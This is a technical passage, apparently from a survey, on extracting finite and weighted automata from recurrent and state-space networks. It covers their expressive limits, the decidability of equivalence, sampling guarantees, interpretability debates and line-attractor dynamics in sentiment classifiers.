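|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy condition, the clusters recover the transitions fairly well, but so do clusters from a transformer with random weights. An untrained network's activations probably still reflect the most recent symbol, which is enough here to identify the state. Training made a clear difference only in the medium condition. Anyone who extracts plausible states from a trained network should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained one.

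In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than shuffled states, even though the transformers' predictions were close to the theoretical optimum in all three conditions. The best possible predictor for such data keeps a probability for each of the four hidden states and updates these probabilities after every symbol, so its internal state can vary continuously.

Abdullah X also replaced the activations at one position with the centre of a cluster to test whether this produced the corresponding state's predictions. In the easy condition, the correct centre reduced the divergence from those predictions from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong centre raised it to 0.938, so the clusters did affect the output in this condition. He then swapped in activations from other sequences. Activations from a different cluster changed the output more than activations from the same cluster, by 0.227 in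 the easy condition but only 0.002 in the hard one.

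## When can no small automaton copy the network?

The automata for text agreed with their LSTMs on at most 84% of headlines and 94% of comments. A better extraction method might raise those figures, but some networks have no small automaton that gives the same outputs. Even with a good candidate, confirming that it matches the network on every input can be very slow or impossible.

### Counting

No DFA accepts exactly the strings a^n b^n, which consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose a DFA has 50 states. There are 51 prefixes from the empty string to a^50, so two of them, say a^20 and a^30, must lead to the same state. The DFA then treats all continuations of the two alike. If it accepts a^20 b^20, it also accepts a^30 b^20, which is wrong. The same argument works for any number of states.

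A DFA can still recognize a^n b^n up to a fixed limit on n. The smallest DFA that accepts exactly the strings a^n b^n with n from 1 to N has 2N + 2 states, or 202 for N = 100.

An LSTM can keep the count in a single component of its cell, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). When the forget gate and the input gate are both 1, the cell adds the new content to the old. If the new content is +1 for every "a" and −1 for every "b", the component holds the difference between the two counts, and the hidden state shows whether that difference is zero.

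A GRU can't count this way. Its update is

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) h̃_t

where the gate z_t is between 0 and 1, so each new value lies between the old value and the new content h̃_t. Both of these stay between −1 and 1. A long count has to fit into that range in ever smaller steps, and with a fixed number of bits per unit, the steps run out. The simple tanh network has the same problem. A simple network with ReLU in place of tanh can count, using one unit for the a's and another for the b's, but such networks are notoriously hard to train.

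An LSTM can't count indefinitely either, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. Any network on a real computer has finitely many possible states, so some DFA always matches its yes-or-no answers. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that DFAs recognise. But a DFA would need more than 33 million states to count as far as a 32-bit LSTM could. Even ten 32-bit units have 2^320 possible combinations of values, or about 10^96.

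Weiss and colleagues also tested what networks learn in practice by training one-layer networks with ten units on a^n b^n, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, but then began to accept strings with one extra "b" because its gates don't quite reach their limits. If a network adds 0.99 for each "a" and subtracts only 0.98 for each "b", the error grows by 0.01 with every pair. The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, accepting one extra "b" for n above 38 and two for n above 97. On 1,000 test strings whose two counts differed by at most four, the LSTM was right on all of them and the GRU on 87%.

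An exact copy of this GRU would have to reproduce its mistakes, so the 202-state DFA for the intended language, which makes none, would not be an exact copy.

### Which networks are weighted automata?

A weighted automaton can count because its running vector can take infinitely many values. Two states are enough for the number of a's minus the number of b's. With the start vector (1, 0), the end vector (0, 1) and the matrices

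M_a = rows (1, 1) and (0, 1),  M_b = rows (1, −1) and (0, 1)

the first entry of the running vector stays at 1 and the second is the count.

Some networks still can't be written as weighted automata, as Merrill, Weiss and colleagues showed in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020). They call a network rational if each component of its hidden state can be computed by a weighted automaton. To simplify the problem, they studied saturated networks, in which every gate and tanh has reached a limiting value. Their hierarchy includes the QRNN, a gated network whose gates depend on the last few symbols but not on the hidden state.

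| Saturated network | Number of possible states after n symbols | Rational? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tanh network, GRU | Fixed, whatever n is | Yes |
| QRNN | Grows like a power of n | Yes |
| LSTM | Grows like a power of n | No |

The LSTM fails because its gates can depend on the count itself. Suppose it adds 1 for every "a" and subtracts 1 for every "b", but never goes below zero. Part of the Hankel matrix, the table of outputs for prefixes and continuations that the spectral method uses, looks like this:

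| Prefix | Followed by nothing | "b" | "bb" | "bbb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "aa" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "aaa" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each new row has a nonzero entry in a column where all earlier rows have zeros, so it can't be a sum of multiples of them. The rank therefore grows without limit as the table grows, and no WFA computes this function. If the count could go below zero, the rank would be two.

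The "yes" for the GRU does not guarantee a small automaton. The proof builds one with a state for each configuration of the network, and 50 units with two possible values each already have about 10^15 configurations. The result also assumes saturation, but trained networks are rarely saturated. Merrill and colleagues expect the networks to rank in the same order by what they can learn in practice, but they did not prove it.

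Weighted automata can also do things these networks can't. For example, one WFA reads a binary number and outputs its value, so "101" gives 5. The value can double with every digit, but the units of a GRU never exceed 1 and an LSTM's cell grows by at most 1 per step.

The second-order networks of Wang and colleagues become exact WFAs if we remove their squashing function and make the output a weighted sum of the units. The WFA then has as many states as the network has units.

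### State-space models

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are linear recurrent layers, and there are some fairly small automata that they can't copy.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each symbol rearranges them. A DFA can track their order with 120 states, one for each order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) argues that with a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba can't do this for sequences of every length. In its experiments, one-layer classical networks learned the task easily, while S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. The theoretical result depends on a widely believed conjecture, which *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

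Parity is a simpler case that doesn't need the conjecture. A linear layer can track parity with a single number by multiplying it by −1 at every "a". If all the multipliers are between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, the sign never changes. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that no linear network of finite precision can compute parity if its transition matrices have only positive eigenvalues. This fits the 51% that Danieli and colleagues measured for Mamba2. Negative eigenvalues remove this obstacle, and a linear network with suitable products of matrices can recognise any regular language.

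According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), doubling a single coefficient is enough to let one layer of a design called DeltaNet track parity. Merrill and colleagues, in their work on Olmo Hybrid, list RWKV-7 and PD-SSM among the newer designs that can track more complicated states. But *M²RNN* (2026) notes that positive eigenvalues are still typical in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

*Yggdrasil* (2026) cites a more precise result, that state-space models with non-negative gates and finite precision recognise exactly the star-free languages. A regular language is star-free if repeating a string never makes its smallest DFA cycle through several states, as repeating "a" does in parity. The language in the negation example is star-free. It would not be if a second "not" cancelled the first, because a row of "not"s would then make the DFA switch back and forth between two states.

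State-space models can still be hard to copy. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that they can also express structures nested to a limited depth and a range of counter languages, the family that includes a^n b^n. Even limited nesting can require a very large automaton.

### Nested brackets

Suppose there are k types of bracket and at most m of them can be open at once. The state of a DFA has to record which brackets are open and in what order. The number of possible lists is

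1 + k + k² + … + k^m = (k^(m+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

With ten bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four, the automaton needs 11,111 states, plus one for strings that have already broken the rules. We can't merge any of them, because each list of open brackets needs its own sequence of closing brackets. Some extraction runs have produced larger DFAs, with over 30,000 states, but nobody can read an automaton of that size.

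A general WFA can't do better if it has to output 1 for balanced strings and 0 for all others. Part of its Hankel matrix has a row for one prefix per list of open brackets, and a column for each matching sequence of closing brackets. Each of these rows contains a single 1, and no two rows have it in the same column, so the matrix has rank at least 11,111.

An LSTM needs only 44 units for the same task. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, proved that 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units are enough to give every permitted next symbol a probability above some threshold and every forbidden one a probability below it. (A simple recurrent network needs 88 units by their construction.)

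Their LSTM uses its cell as a stack with m slots:

1. When a bracket opens, the input gate lets its code into the first empty slot, and the forget gate preserves the rest.
2. When a bracket closes, the forget gate erases the last full slot.
3. The output gate passes on only the last full slot, which determines the closing bracket that can come next.

With ten types, each slot has 11 units. Four hold the type as a binary number, four hold the same digits inverted, and three help set the threshold so that the output layer can recognise each type from a weighted sum.

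The LSTM is much smaller because it stores each level in its own slot and applies the same rules whatever is in the other slots. A DFA has one state for every combination of slot contents and repeats the rules in each. Allowing a fifth level adds 11 units to the LSTM but increases the DFA to 111,111 states. Hewitt and colleagues give an example with 100,000 types and a depth of three, for which the LSTM needs 150 units and the DFA would need about 10^15 states.

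The construction only shows that suitable weights exist, so they also trained LSTMs of the predicted sizes on examples. They used 2 to 128 types of bracket and depths of three and five, then tested the networks on strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 20 million training tokens, the error in predicting the right closing bracket was below 10^−4 in every case. For the largest language, with 128 types and a depth of five, the LSTM had 100 units, while the DFA needs about 35 billion states. Even if every training token had led to a different state, training would have covered less than 0.06% of them. The LSTM must have learned something more general than a list of states, and an extraction method that counts observed transitions would miss nearly the whole automaton.

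### How deeply do sentences nest?

One reply is that human sentences don't nest deeply. In "the boys the teacher knows run", two subjects still lack verbs when we reach "teacher". A third level makes such sentences hard to follow. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of nesting rarely goes deeper than three levels.

This is a good reply to the objection that language is beyond any DFA, and for narrow questions it also keeps the automaton small. If we only want to know whether each open subject is singular or plural, k = 2, and a depth of three needs 15 states, which is few enough to draw. So an automaton for subject–verb agreement may be realistic even if one for everything the network does isn't.

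But limited depth doesn't limit how much there is to remember at each level. If a DFA must distinguish 100 kinds of open clause, it needs 1,010,101 states to track up to three levels of nesting. Information unrelated to nesting also multiplies the number of states. A network that tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a text, such as whether it is about a film or whether it has mentioned a price, can store each fact in its own unit. A DFA needs 2^20 states, more than a million, to track the same facts.

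The reply is also about what people write, while the automaton is supposed to describe what the network does. An automaton that stops at three levels doesn't predict how the network will respond to a fourth, which matters to anyone looking for unusual inputs that make the network fail.

An approximate automaton can leave out rare combinations and still agree with the network on most texts, so we need a way to measure how much it leaves out.

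### Checking for an exact match

We can quickly decide whether two DFAs accept the same strings by searching through pairs of states. The results for recurrent networks are much worse. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studied language models with one recurrent layer, ReLU and rational weights. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compared such networks with weighted automata. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, and hard if an algorithm exists but may take far too long to run.

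| Question | Type of network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two networks give every string the same probability? | One layer, ReLU, rational weights | Undecidable |
| Do a network and an automaton give every string the same probability? | One layer, ReLU, rational weights | Undecidable |
| Do they agree on all strings up to a given length? | One layer, ReLU, rational weights | EXP-hard |
| Do their probabilities for some string differ by more than c? | One layer, any computable activation, probabilities that add up to 1 | Decidable |
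| Does this happen for a string up to a given length? | One layer, any computable activation, probabilities that add up to 1 | NP-hard |

The proofs of undecidability rely on such a network's ability to simulate any computer program in its hidden state, one step per symbol. As it reads a string of a's, the network gives another "a" and the end of the string a probability of ½ each while the program runs, and changes these probabilities if the program stops. An automaton with a single state can give ½ and ½ forever, so it matches the network if and only if the program never stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Therefore, no algorithm can check for every network whether an automaton copies it, even if the automaton has only one state and the alphabet only one letter.

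Chen and colleagues use the same idea to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a network would work equally well with fewer units, or whether the probabilities it gives to finite strings add up to 1.

These results require unlimited numerical precision, since the hidden state has to hold the program's entire memory. With finite precision, we could in principle check all the network's states, but there may be 10^96 of them. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether the undecidability result holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

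The hardness results apply more narrowly than the table suggests. The proof of EXP-hardness relies on very large length limits. A limit of a billion symbols takes only ten digits to write, but running the network that far takes a billion steps. The proof therefore doesn't show that the problem is hard for texts of ordinary length.

Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that comparing a network with an automaton is also NP-hard for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. The network in their proof gives the same probabilities for the next symbol whatever it has read. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, where a symbol can lead to several states at once. The proof therefore doesn't show that the comparison is hard for automata in which each symbol leads to exactly one state, such as those from the weighted version of L*.

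The decidable case isn't much help for text either. The algorithm lists strings until their total probability is at least 1 − c under both models. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either model, so the two can't differ by more than c on it. But at a perplexity of 60.5, which Suresh and colleagues measured for their LSTM, a typical 20-word sentence has a probability of about 10^−36. Two language models can therefore differ by less than 0.01 on every sentence and still make completely different predictions. If we choose a c small enough to tell them apart, the list becomes too long to compute.

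### What a random sample can guarantee

Mayr and Yovine extract automata with a weaker guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement ε and a tolerated risk δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

To get this guarantee, L* answers each equivalence query by comparing the automaton and the network on random strings. If they disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that r random strings all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^r, which is at most e^(−εr). Because L* may propose many automata, each check gets only part of the total risk: δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. For the i-th check, the number of strings is therefore

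r_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

rounded up. With ε and δ both at 1%, the first check takes 530 strings and the tenth takes 1,154. All ten together take about 8,400, which a computer can process in seconds. The numbers don't depend on the size of the network, the vocabulary or the length of the strings.

This guarantee holds even for networks where an exact check is impossible, but it only covers inputs drawn at random from the same source as the sample. Even if the automaton and the network disagree on less than 1% of such inputs, those few can include all the ones we care about.

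High agreement on random strings can mean little, as the language a^n b^n shows. Suppose we sample strings of 20 letters, choosing each letter at random from "a" and "b". Only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings belongs to the language, so an automaton with a single state that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on more than 99.9999% of them. It would pass the first check with 530 strings about 99.95% of the time, even though it cannot count.

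A sample can miss rare mistakes on text in the same way. If the automaton and a review classifier disagree on one review in 10,000, a sample of 530 reviews will contain no disagreement about 95% of the time. To be 99% confident that they disagree on fewer than one review in a million, we would need to test about 4.6 million reviews and find no disagreements.

A larger sample doesn't help if the automaton is then used on texts from a different source. Suppose it is wrong on exactly those reviews where other words separate "not" from the opinion word, as in "not very good". If 0.5% of the sampled reviews contain such a phrase, the automaton is within the 1% limit. On a website where 20% of reviews contain one, it is wrong on 20%. The original guarantee still holds, because it covers only reviews from the source that was sampled.

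We can extend the guarantee if we know how much the two sources differ. If no kind of text is more than ten times as common in the new source as in the old one, disagreement is at most ten times as common, so a limit of 1% becomes 10%. The guarantee sets no limit on disagreement for texts that never occur in the old source, and someone who writes inputs to fool a classifier can choose such texts.

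### Agreement outside the training data

In the earlier tests on strings of 1,000 symbols from artificial languages, most of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's DFAs still agreed closely with their networks, while Omlin and Giles's DFAs disagreed more often.

The counting experiment gives a more extreme case. A DFA for a^n b^n up to n = 100 gives the right answer for every string of this form in the LSTM's training range. From n = 101 to about n = 256, the LSTM still accepts these strings but the DFA rejects them all, a difference that no test within the training range would have revealed.

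Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well an automaton extracted from a natural-language network agrees with that network on texts from a different source. The agreement rates for headlines and comments were all measured on texts from the same collections as the training texts. When Wei and colleagues attacked their LSTMs with altered texts, they didn't report whether the automaton's label changed too. Running both models on the altered texts, or on headlines from another newspaper, would be an easy way to start.

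## Does an automaton that agrees with the network explain it?

Even if an extracted automaton passes every test of agreement with the network, someone who wants to understand the network still has to be able to follow the automaton. They also need to know whether the network uses anything like the automaton's states, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways.

### Can a person read it?

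Reading the 32 million matrix entries of Wei and colleagues' main automaton at one per second would take more than a year. Influence scores are shorter, but they average over the states, which removes information about individual ones. Ayache and colleagues propose limiting the number of states by keeping the rank low, but even five states with a vocabulary of 20,317 words give about half a million entries. The negation example is easy to read because it has only four states and nearly all of its words share a single column.

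Cuartas Granada and colleagues leave the automaton as it is and explain its decisions one at a time. They prove that a huge automaton can have short explanations, using the strings of a's and b's whose n-th symbol from the end is "a". A DFA has no advance information about where a string ends, so its states must keep track of the last n symbols. This takes at least 2^n states, which is more than a million for n = 20. Each decision still depends on only one symbol, so naming that symbol explains the decision completely.

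To find a minimal set of positions that guarantees the result, their algorithm starts with every position fixed and tries to free them one by one. A position stays free if every way of filling the free positions gives the same result. One of their DFAs accepts "abcd" and "bccc", among other words, but rejects "accc". Going from left to right, the algorithm explains the rejection as follows:

1. Freeing the first letter would allow "bccc", which the DFA accepts, so the "a" stays fixed.
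2. The second letter can be free, because the DFA accepts no four-letter word that starts with "a" and ends in "cc".
3. The third letter can be free too, because it accepts none that starts with "a" and ends in "c".
4. Freeing the last letter as well would allow "abcd", so the final "c" stays fixed.

The explanation is therefore the first and last letters. Going from right to left gives the first two letters instead, because every accepted word that starts with "a" continues with "b". Both explanations are correct and minimal, so a user who sees only one may understand the result only partly.

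There are also two minimal ways to change the result, by altering the first letter or by altering the second and fourth together. Each way alters at least one letter in each of the two explanations. This always holds, since otherwise we could change the result while keeping all the letters that supposedly guarantee it. The researchers use this relationship to find all the explanations and all the minimal changes.

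The number of steps needed to find one explanation grows at most in proportion to the alphabet size times the number of states times the square of the text's length. For an alphabet of 50,000 words, 40 states and a text of 20 words, this product is 800 million, which is manageable. Finding all explanations can take much longer, because their number can grow exponentially.

The experiments measured speed. The largest automaton combined 98 signatures of malicious network traffic and had 30,590 states and 2,752,238 transitions. Other automata searched DNA sequences for known patterns or checked paths through mazes. About 1,000 of the maze problems hit the ten-minute time limit. On average, a decision had about 50 minimal explanations of 11 symbols each, which is a lot to read.

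Cuartas Granada and colleagues condense the explanations by scoring each position by the share of explanations that contain it. For "accc", the scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This again gives one number per symbol, and the scores no longer show that the second and fourth letters are alternatives. The researchers did not test whether people find the explanations meaningful.

An explanation taken from the automaton is only a hypothesis about the network. We can test it by keeping the words in the explanation fixed and running the network with many different words in the other positions.

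### Who chooses the states?

An automaton's states may reflect how a researcher divided up the hidden states more than anything in the network. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen bases this objection on the standard definition of a state, under which two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden states that lie close together don't always meet this condition.

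Kolen's example is a three-unit network that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of each other and let it run without input. By the seventh step, some runs output A and others B. After fifty steps, the states had spread over the whole region that the network visits. An automaton with all thousand starting states in one cell would therefore appear to move at random, and smaller cells would only delay the apparent randomness.

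His second example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r), and gets runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly the same length. If we pool the runs from points moving at many different speeds, we get a language that no DFA recognises, since the number of l's depends on the number of r's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a more complex class. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines which kind of machine a system seems to be.

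The circle is less convincing than the three-unit network. With two regions, a single point moving at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, and with three regions, at most seven different sequences. The unbounded counting appears only because Kolen pools many points, whereas someone extracting an automaton usually has one trained network.

Casey's proof about networks that have learned a regular language, from *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), is also a reply to Kolen. The states of such a network are a property of the network rather than the observer's choice. A corollary states that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. Casey later published *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* because the corollary's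 proof was technically incorrect.

Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can represent a DFA's states as regions of the hidden space. But they add that the networks can generalise in ways that go beyond a DFA, and Casey's theorem doesn't cover those cases.

L* avoids much of Kolen's objection because it already uses his definition of a state. The spectral method doesn't divide the hidden states either. But both methods build the automaton from outputs, so its states tell us little about how the network stores anything. Clustering uses the hidden states, but the researcher chooses the number and shape of the clusters. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a network trained to predict language, and they say these machines give a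 detailed view of its operations. On Kolen's argument, some of that detail may come from how the method divides the hidden states.

Kolen's objection concerns people who want to understand the network. He sees no problem with obtaining a useful automaton and discarding the network.

### Networks that count along a line

The hidden states of trained sentiment classifiers don't spread out as in Kolen's example, but they don't form separate clusters either. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and a fourth, simpler gated design on three collections of reviews. They then looked for hidden states at which each network stays put when it reads nothing informative. At such a fixed point h*,

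h* ≈ f(h*, 0)

They searched for these points by minimising the squared distance between h and f(h, 0) from many starting states, and found about 500 in each network. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the points lay along a single, nearly straight curve. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states. The hidden states of an untrained LSTM varied in many more dimensions.

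Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The output layer's weights pointed along the line, so the prediction depended on the state's position on it. The researchers describe the LSTM's main activity as "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used".

This only works if the state stays where the last word left it. Near a fixed point, a small displacement in certain directions (eigenvectors) shrinks by a constant factor λ with every word. Its time constant

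τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

is the number of words after which about 37% of the displacement remains. The longest time constant was about 1,000 words and belonged to the direction along the line. The next two were about 100 words, and the others were shorter. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a displacement with τ = 1,000 keeps 84% of its size and one with τ = 100 keeps 17%.

Kolen's first objection is therefore weak for these networks, since small differences between hidden states either fade or stay about the same size. His second objection is stronger, because a continuous line has no natural boundaries between states, so the researcher must choose how to divide it into clusters.

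The line is also only an approximation. When the researchers replaced the LSTM's update with the linear one from the nearest fixed point, the error was about 10% after one word and grew over many words. The linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the real one. But a linear model they trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task is nearly linear. One simple recurrent network behaved differently, with an unstable oscillation.

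Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied tasks with more labels, again mostly with GRUs. The shape of the fixed points depended on the task:

| Task | Shape | What the network tracks |
|---|---|---|
| News in three categories | Triangle | Relative evidence for each category |
| News in four categories | Tetrahedron | Relative evidence for each category |
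| Reviews with one to five stars | Plane | Sentiment and intensity |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | Square | Separate evidence for each emotion |

With N categories, only the differences between their scores matter, so N − 1 numbers are enough. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this on artificial texts with up to ten categories, where N − 1 dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation. On the five-star reviews, two dimensions accounted for over 98%. They could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurs in each class, without looking at the network. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, could reduce that number. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes this accumulation of evidence as the common mechanism of sentiment analysis and general text classification.

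### Why clusters fit a line

States that lie close together on the line have nearly the same output. If we cut the line into short pieces and give each piece its average output, the result agrees well with the network at any given moment. Errors arise when the automaton reads the next word, because its state records only which piece the network was in, not where in that piece it was.

Take a made-up network that starts at 0, adds 0.3 for every "good" and subtracts 0.3 for every "bad". We cut its line at −0.5 and 0.5 into Low, Middle and High. Middle contains the positions −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and "good" leads to High only from 0.3. If the three positions are equally common, the extracted automaton moves from Middle to High with weight 1/3:

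| Text | Network | Weight on High in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | Middle | 33% |
| "good good" | High | 56% |
| "good" five times | High | 87% |

The automaton also doesn't record how far into High the network has moved. After ten "good"s, three "bad"s leave the network in High, at 2.1, but after two "good"s they take it to −0.3. The automaton treats these two cases alike once all of its weight is on High. The network keeps a running total, but someone who read this automaton would think that it switches at random among three states.

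This may be part of why automata for text lose context. If the headline LSTM of Wei and colleagues works like the networks Aitken and colleagues studied, it needs six dimensions for its seven categories. Even cutting each dimension in half would give 64 cells, more than the 40 clusters Wei and colleagues used.

A weighted automaton can represent a running total exactly if its states don't have to be clusters. The two-state automaton that counts a's minus b's can do this if we replace +1 and −1 with a separate weight for each word. The spectral method could in principle find such an automaton if we apply it to the network's raw score rather than the probability, which is a nonlinear function of the score. So the line is evidence against clusters as an explanation of these networks, but not against weighted automata in general.

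### How a sentiment network handles "not"

A running total ignores word order, so it can't explain negation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied what else a GRU does with Yelp reviews. When they shuffled the words, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to roughly the level of a model that only adds up word scores.

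They first trained networks on an artificial language in which a word like "not" reverses the next four words. Opinion words moved the state along the line, but "not" pushed it off the line for four steps. While it was off the line, the network responded differently to the next opinion word.

They then tested the 10,000 most common words in the real reviews to see which ones change the GRU's response to later words. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words push the state. After such a word, the state drifted back to the line over 5 to 10 steps, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one dimension and 4.3 in the other.

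Finally, they removed the hidden state's component in these two dimensions after every word. Words such as "not" lost their effect, but the GRU still added up positive and negative words. This shows that the GRU needs those dimensions for negation, which agreement between outputs could not show.

This differs from the negation example, where Pending lasts until the next opinion word. A weighted automaton with three states can imitate the fading. Its running vector is (1, s, m), where s is the score and m is the remaining strength of a "not". Each "not" adds 1 to m, and m shrinks to 80% with every word, which corresponds to a time constant of about 4.5 words. "Good" adds 1 − 2m to the score:

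M_not = rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8)

M_good = rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 0.8)

| Neutral words between "not" and "good" | Score with fading | Score in the negation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.28 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.18 | −1 |

The two automata agree on reviews where "not" comes directly before the opinion word, though they describe different mechanisms. We could tell them apart by running the network on texts with more and more neutral words between "not" and the opinion word.

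### Interventions that would decide

To answer most questions about mechanism, we have to change the hidden state and see what happens. Moving it within a cluster should affect the network's later behavior if the network keeps a continuous quantity, but not if it uses a small number of discrete states.

| Change to the hidden state | Prediction with discrete states | Prediction with a continuous quantity |
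|---|---|---|
| Move it slightly along the line, within its cluster | The shift soon disappears | The shift lasts and changes later outputs in proportion |
| Exchange it between two texts in the same cluster | Later outputs stay the same | Each text continues with the other's total |
| Replace it with its cluster's centre after every word | The labels stay the same | Errors build up, especially in long texts |

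The time constant of 1,000 words favours the continuous account on the first test, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated it from an approximation for empty input. An intervention during real reviews would be stronger evidence. Each test also needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used a control when they examined the GRU's starting state, which affects the first words of a review as a word like "extremely" would. Removing the state's component in the two dimensions for modifiers lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points (68 test reviews), while removing its component in two random dimensions had no effect.

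The results could differ between tasks. For example, the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found behave more like states of a DFA. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence can't be the whole solution for language modelling or translation.

### Should we explain the network or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates of every kind. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the original. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on it. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same information. A surrogate could predict a criminal-risk model's output from race even though the model uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Rudin would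 call such a surrogate a summary of predictions rather than an explanation, and for high-stakes decisions she recommends models that people can understand directly.

The argument about the 10% is weaker when we can run both models, because we can then check whether their labels agree on any given text. When they do agree, we still don't know whether they do so for the same reason. Rudin's advice also doesn't help an inspector who has to assess a network that somebody else has put into use. Cuartas Granada and colleagues argue that systems considered interpretable, including finite automata, need explanations too.

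Whether replacing the network is practical depends on how much accuracy is lost. Rudin says that simple models usually do as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. Text isn't such data, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo provide a test. They started with a linear bag-of-words model and added what they had learned from the GRU. Up to 400 modifier words could change the scores of later words, an effect that faded exponentially, and words near the beginning and end of a review could count differently. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

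| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifiers, beginning and end | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full model recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words and beats the LSTM. On IMDB, it beats the GRU but not the LSTM. This is good evidence for Rudin's position, at least for sorting reviews into positive and negative. The model learned from the reviews' labels, not from the GRU's outputs, so similar accuracy doesn't show that it makes the same mistakes as the GRU.

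This model is itself a weighted automaton, built like the three-state one but with more states for the different modifiers. It scores 0.21 percentage points lower than the GRU on Yelp. Its vocabulary is large, but each weight has a clear meaning, such as the score of "good" or how quickly the effect of "not" fades.

### Networks with built-in states

Another option is to make the network itself work like an automaton, which removes the need to extract an approximate copy. Das and Mozer did this in the early 1990s with DOLCE, a recurrent network that clusters its own hidden states during training. They assume that the task needs a finite set of states and that noise from imprecise weights has blurred them, so the network learns to recover the clean state. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth function with a step function after training. Kolen objected that efficient algorithms for learning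 DFAs, such as Angluin's, already existed, so it wasn't clear why anyone should train a network for this.

Several later designs for text use weighted automata. SoPa combines many small automata that each match a short, flexible pattern of words. Rational recurrences are recurrent layers that a weighted automaton can compute exactly. FA-RNN converts hand-written regular expressions into a weighted automaton and then trains its weights. The automaton is certain to be faithful to such a network because the two are the same thing, but after training it can still have too many weights to read.

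*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) applies the idea to networks that choose actions. It restricts the hidden state and the observations to discrete values, runs the network and records every transition in a table with one row per state and one column per observation. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. The resulting machine shows which action follows from each state, but the paper leaves open how to work out what the states mean.
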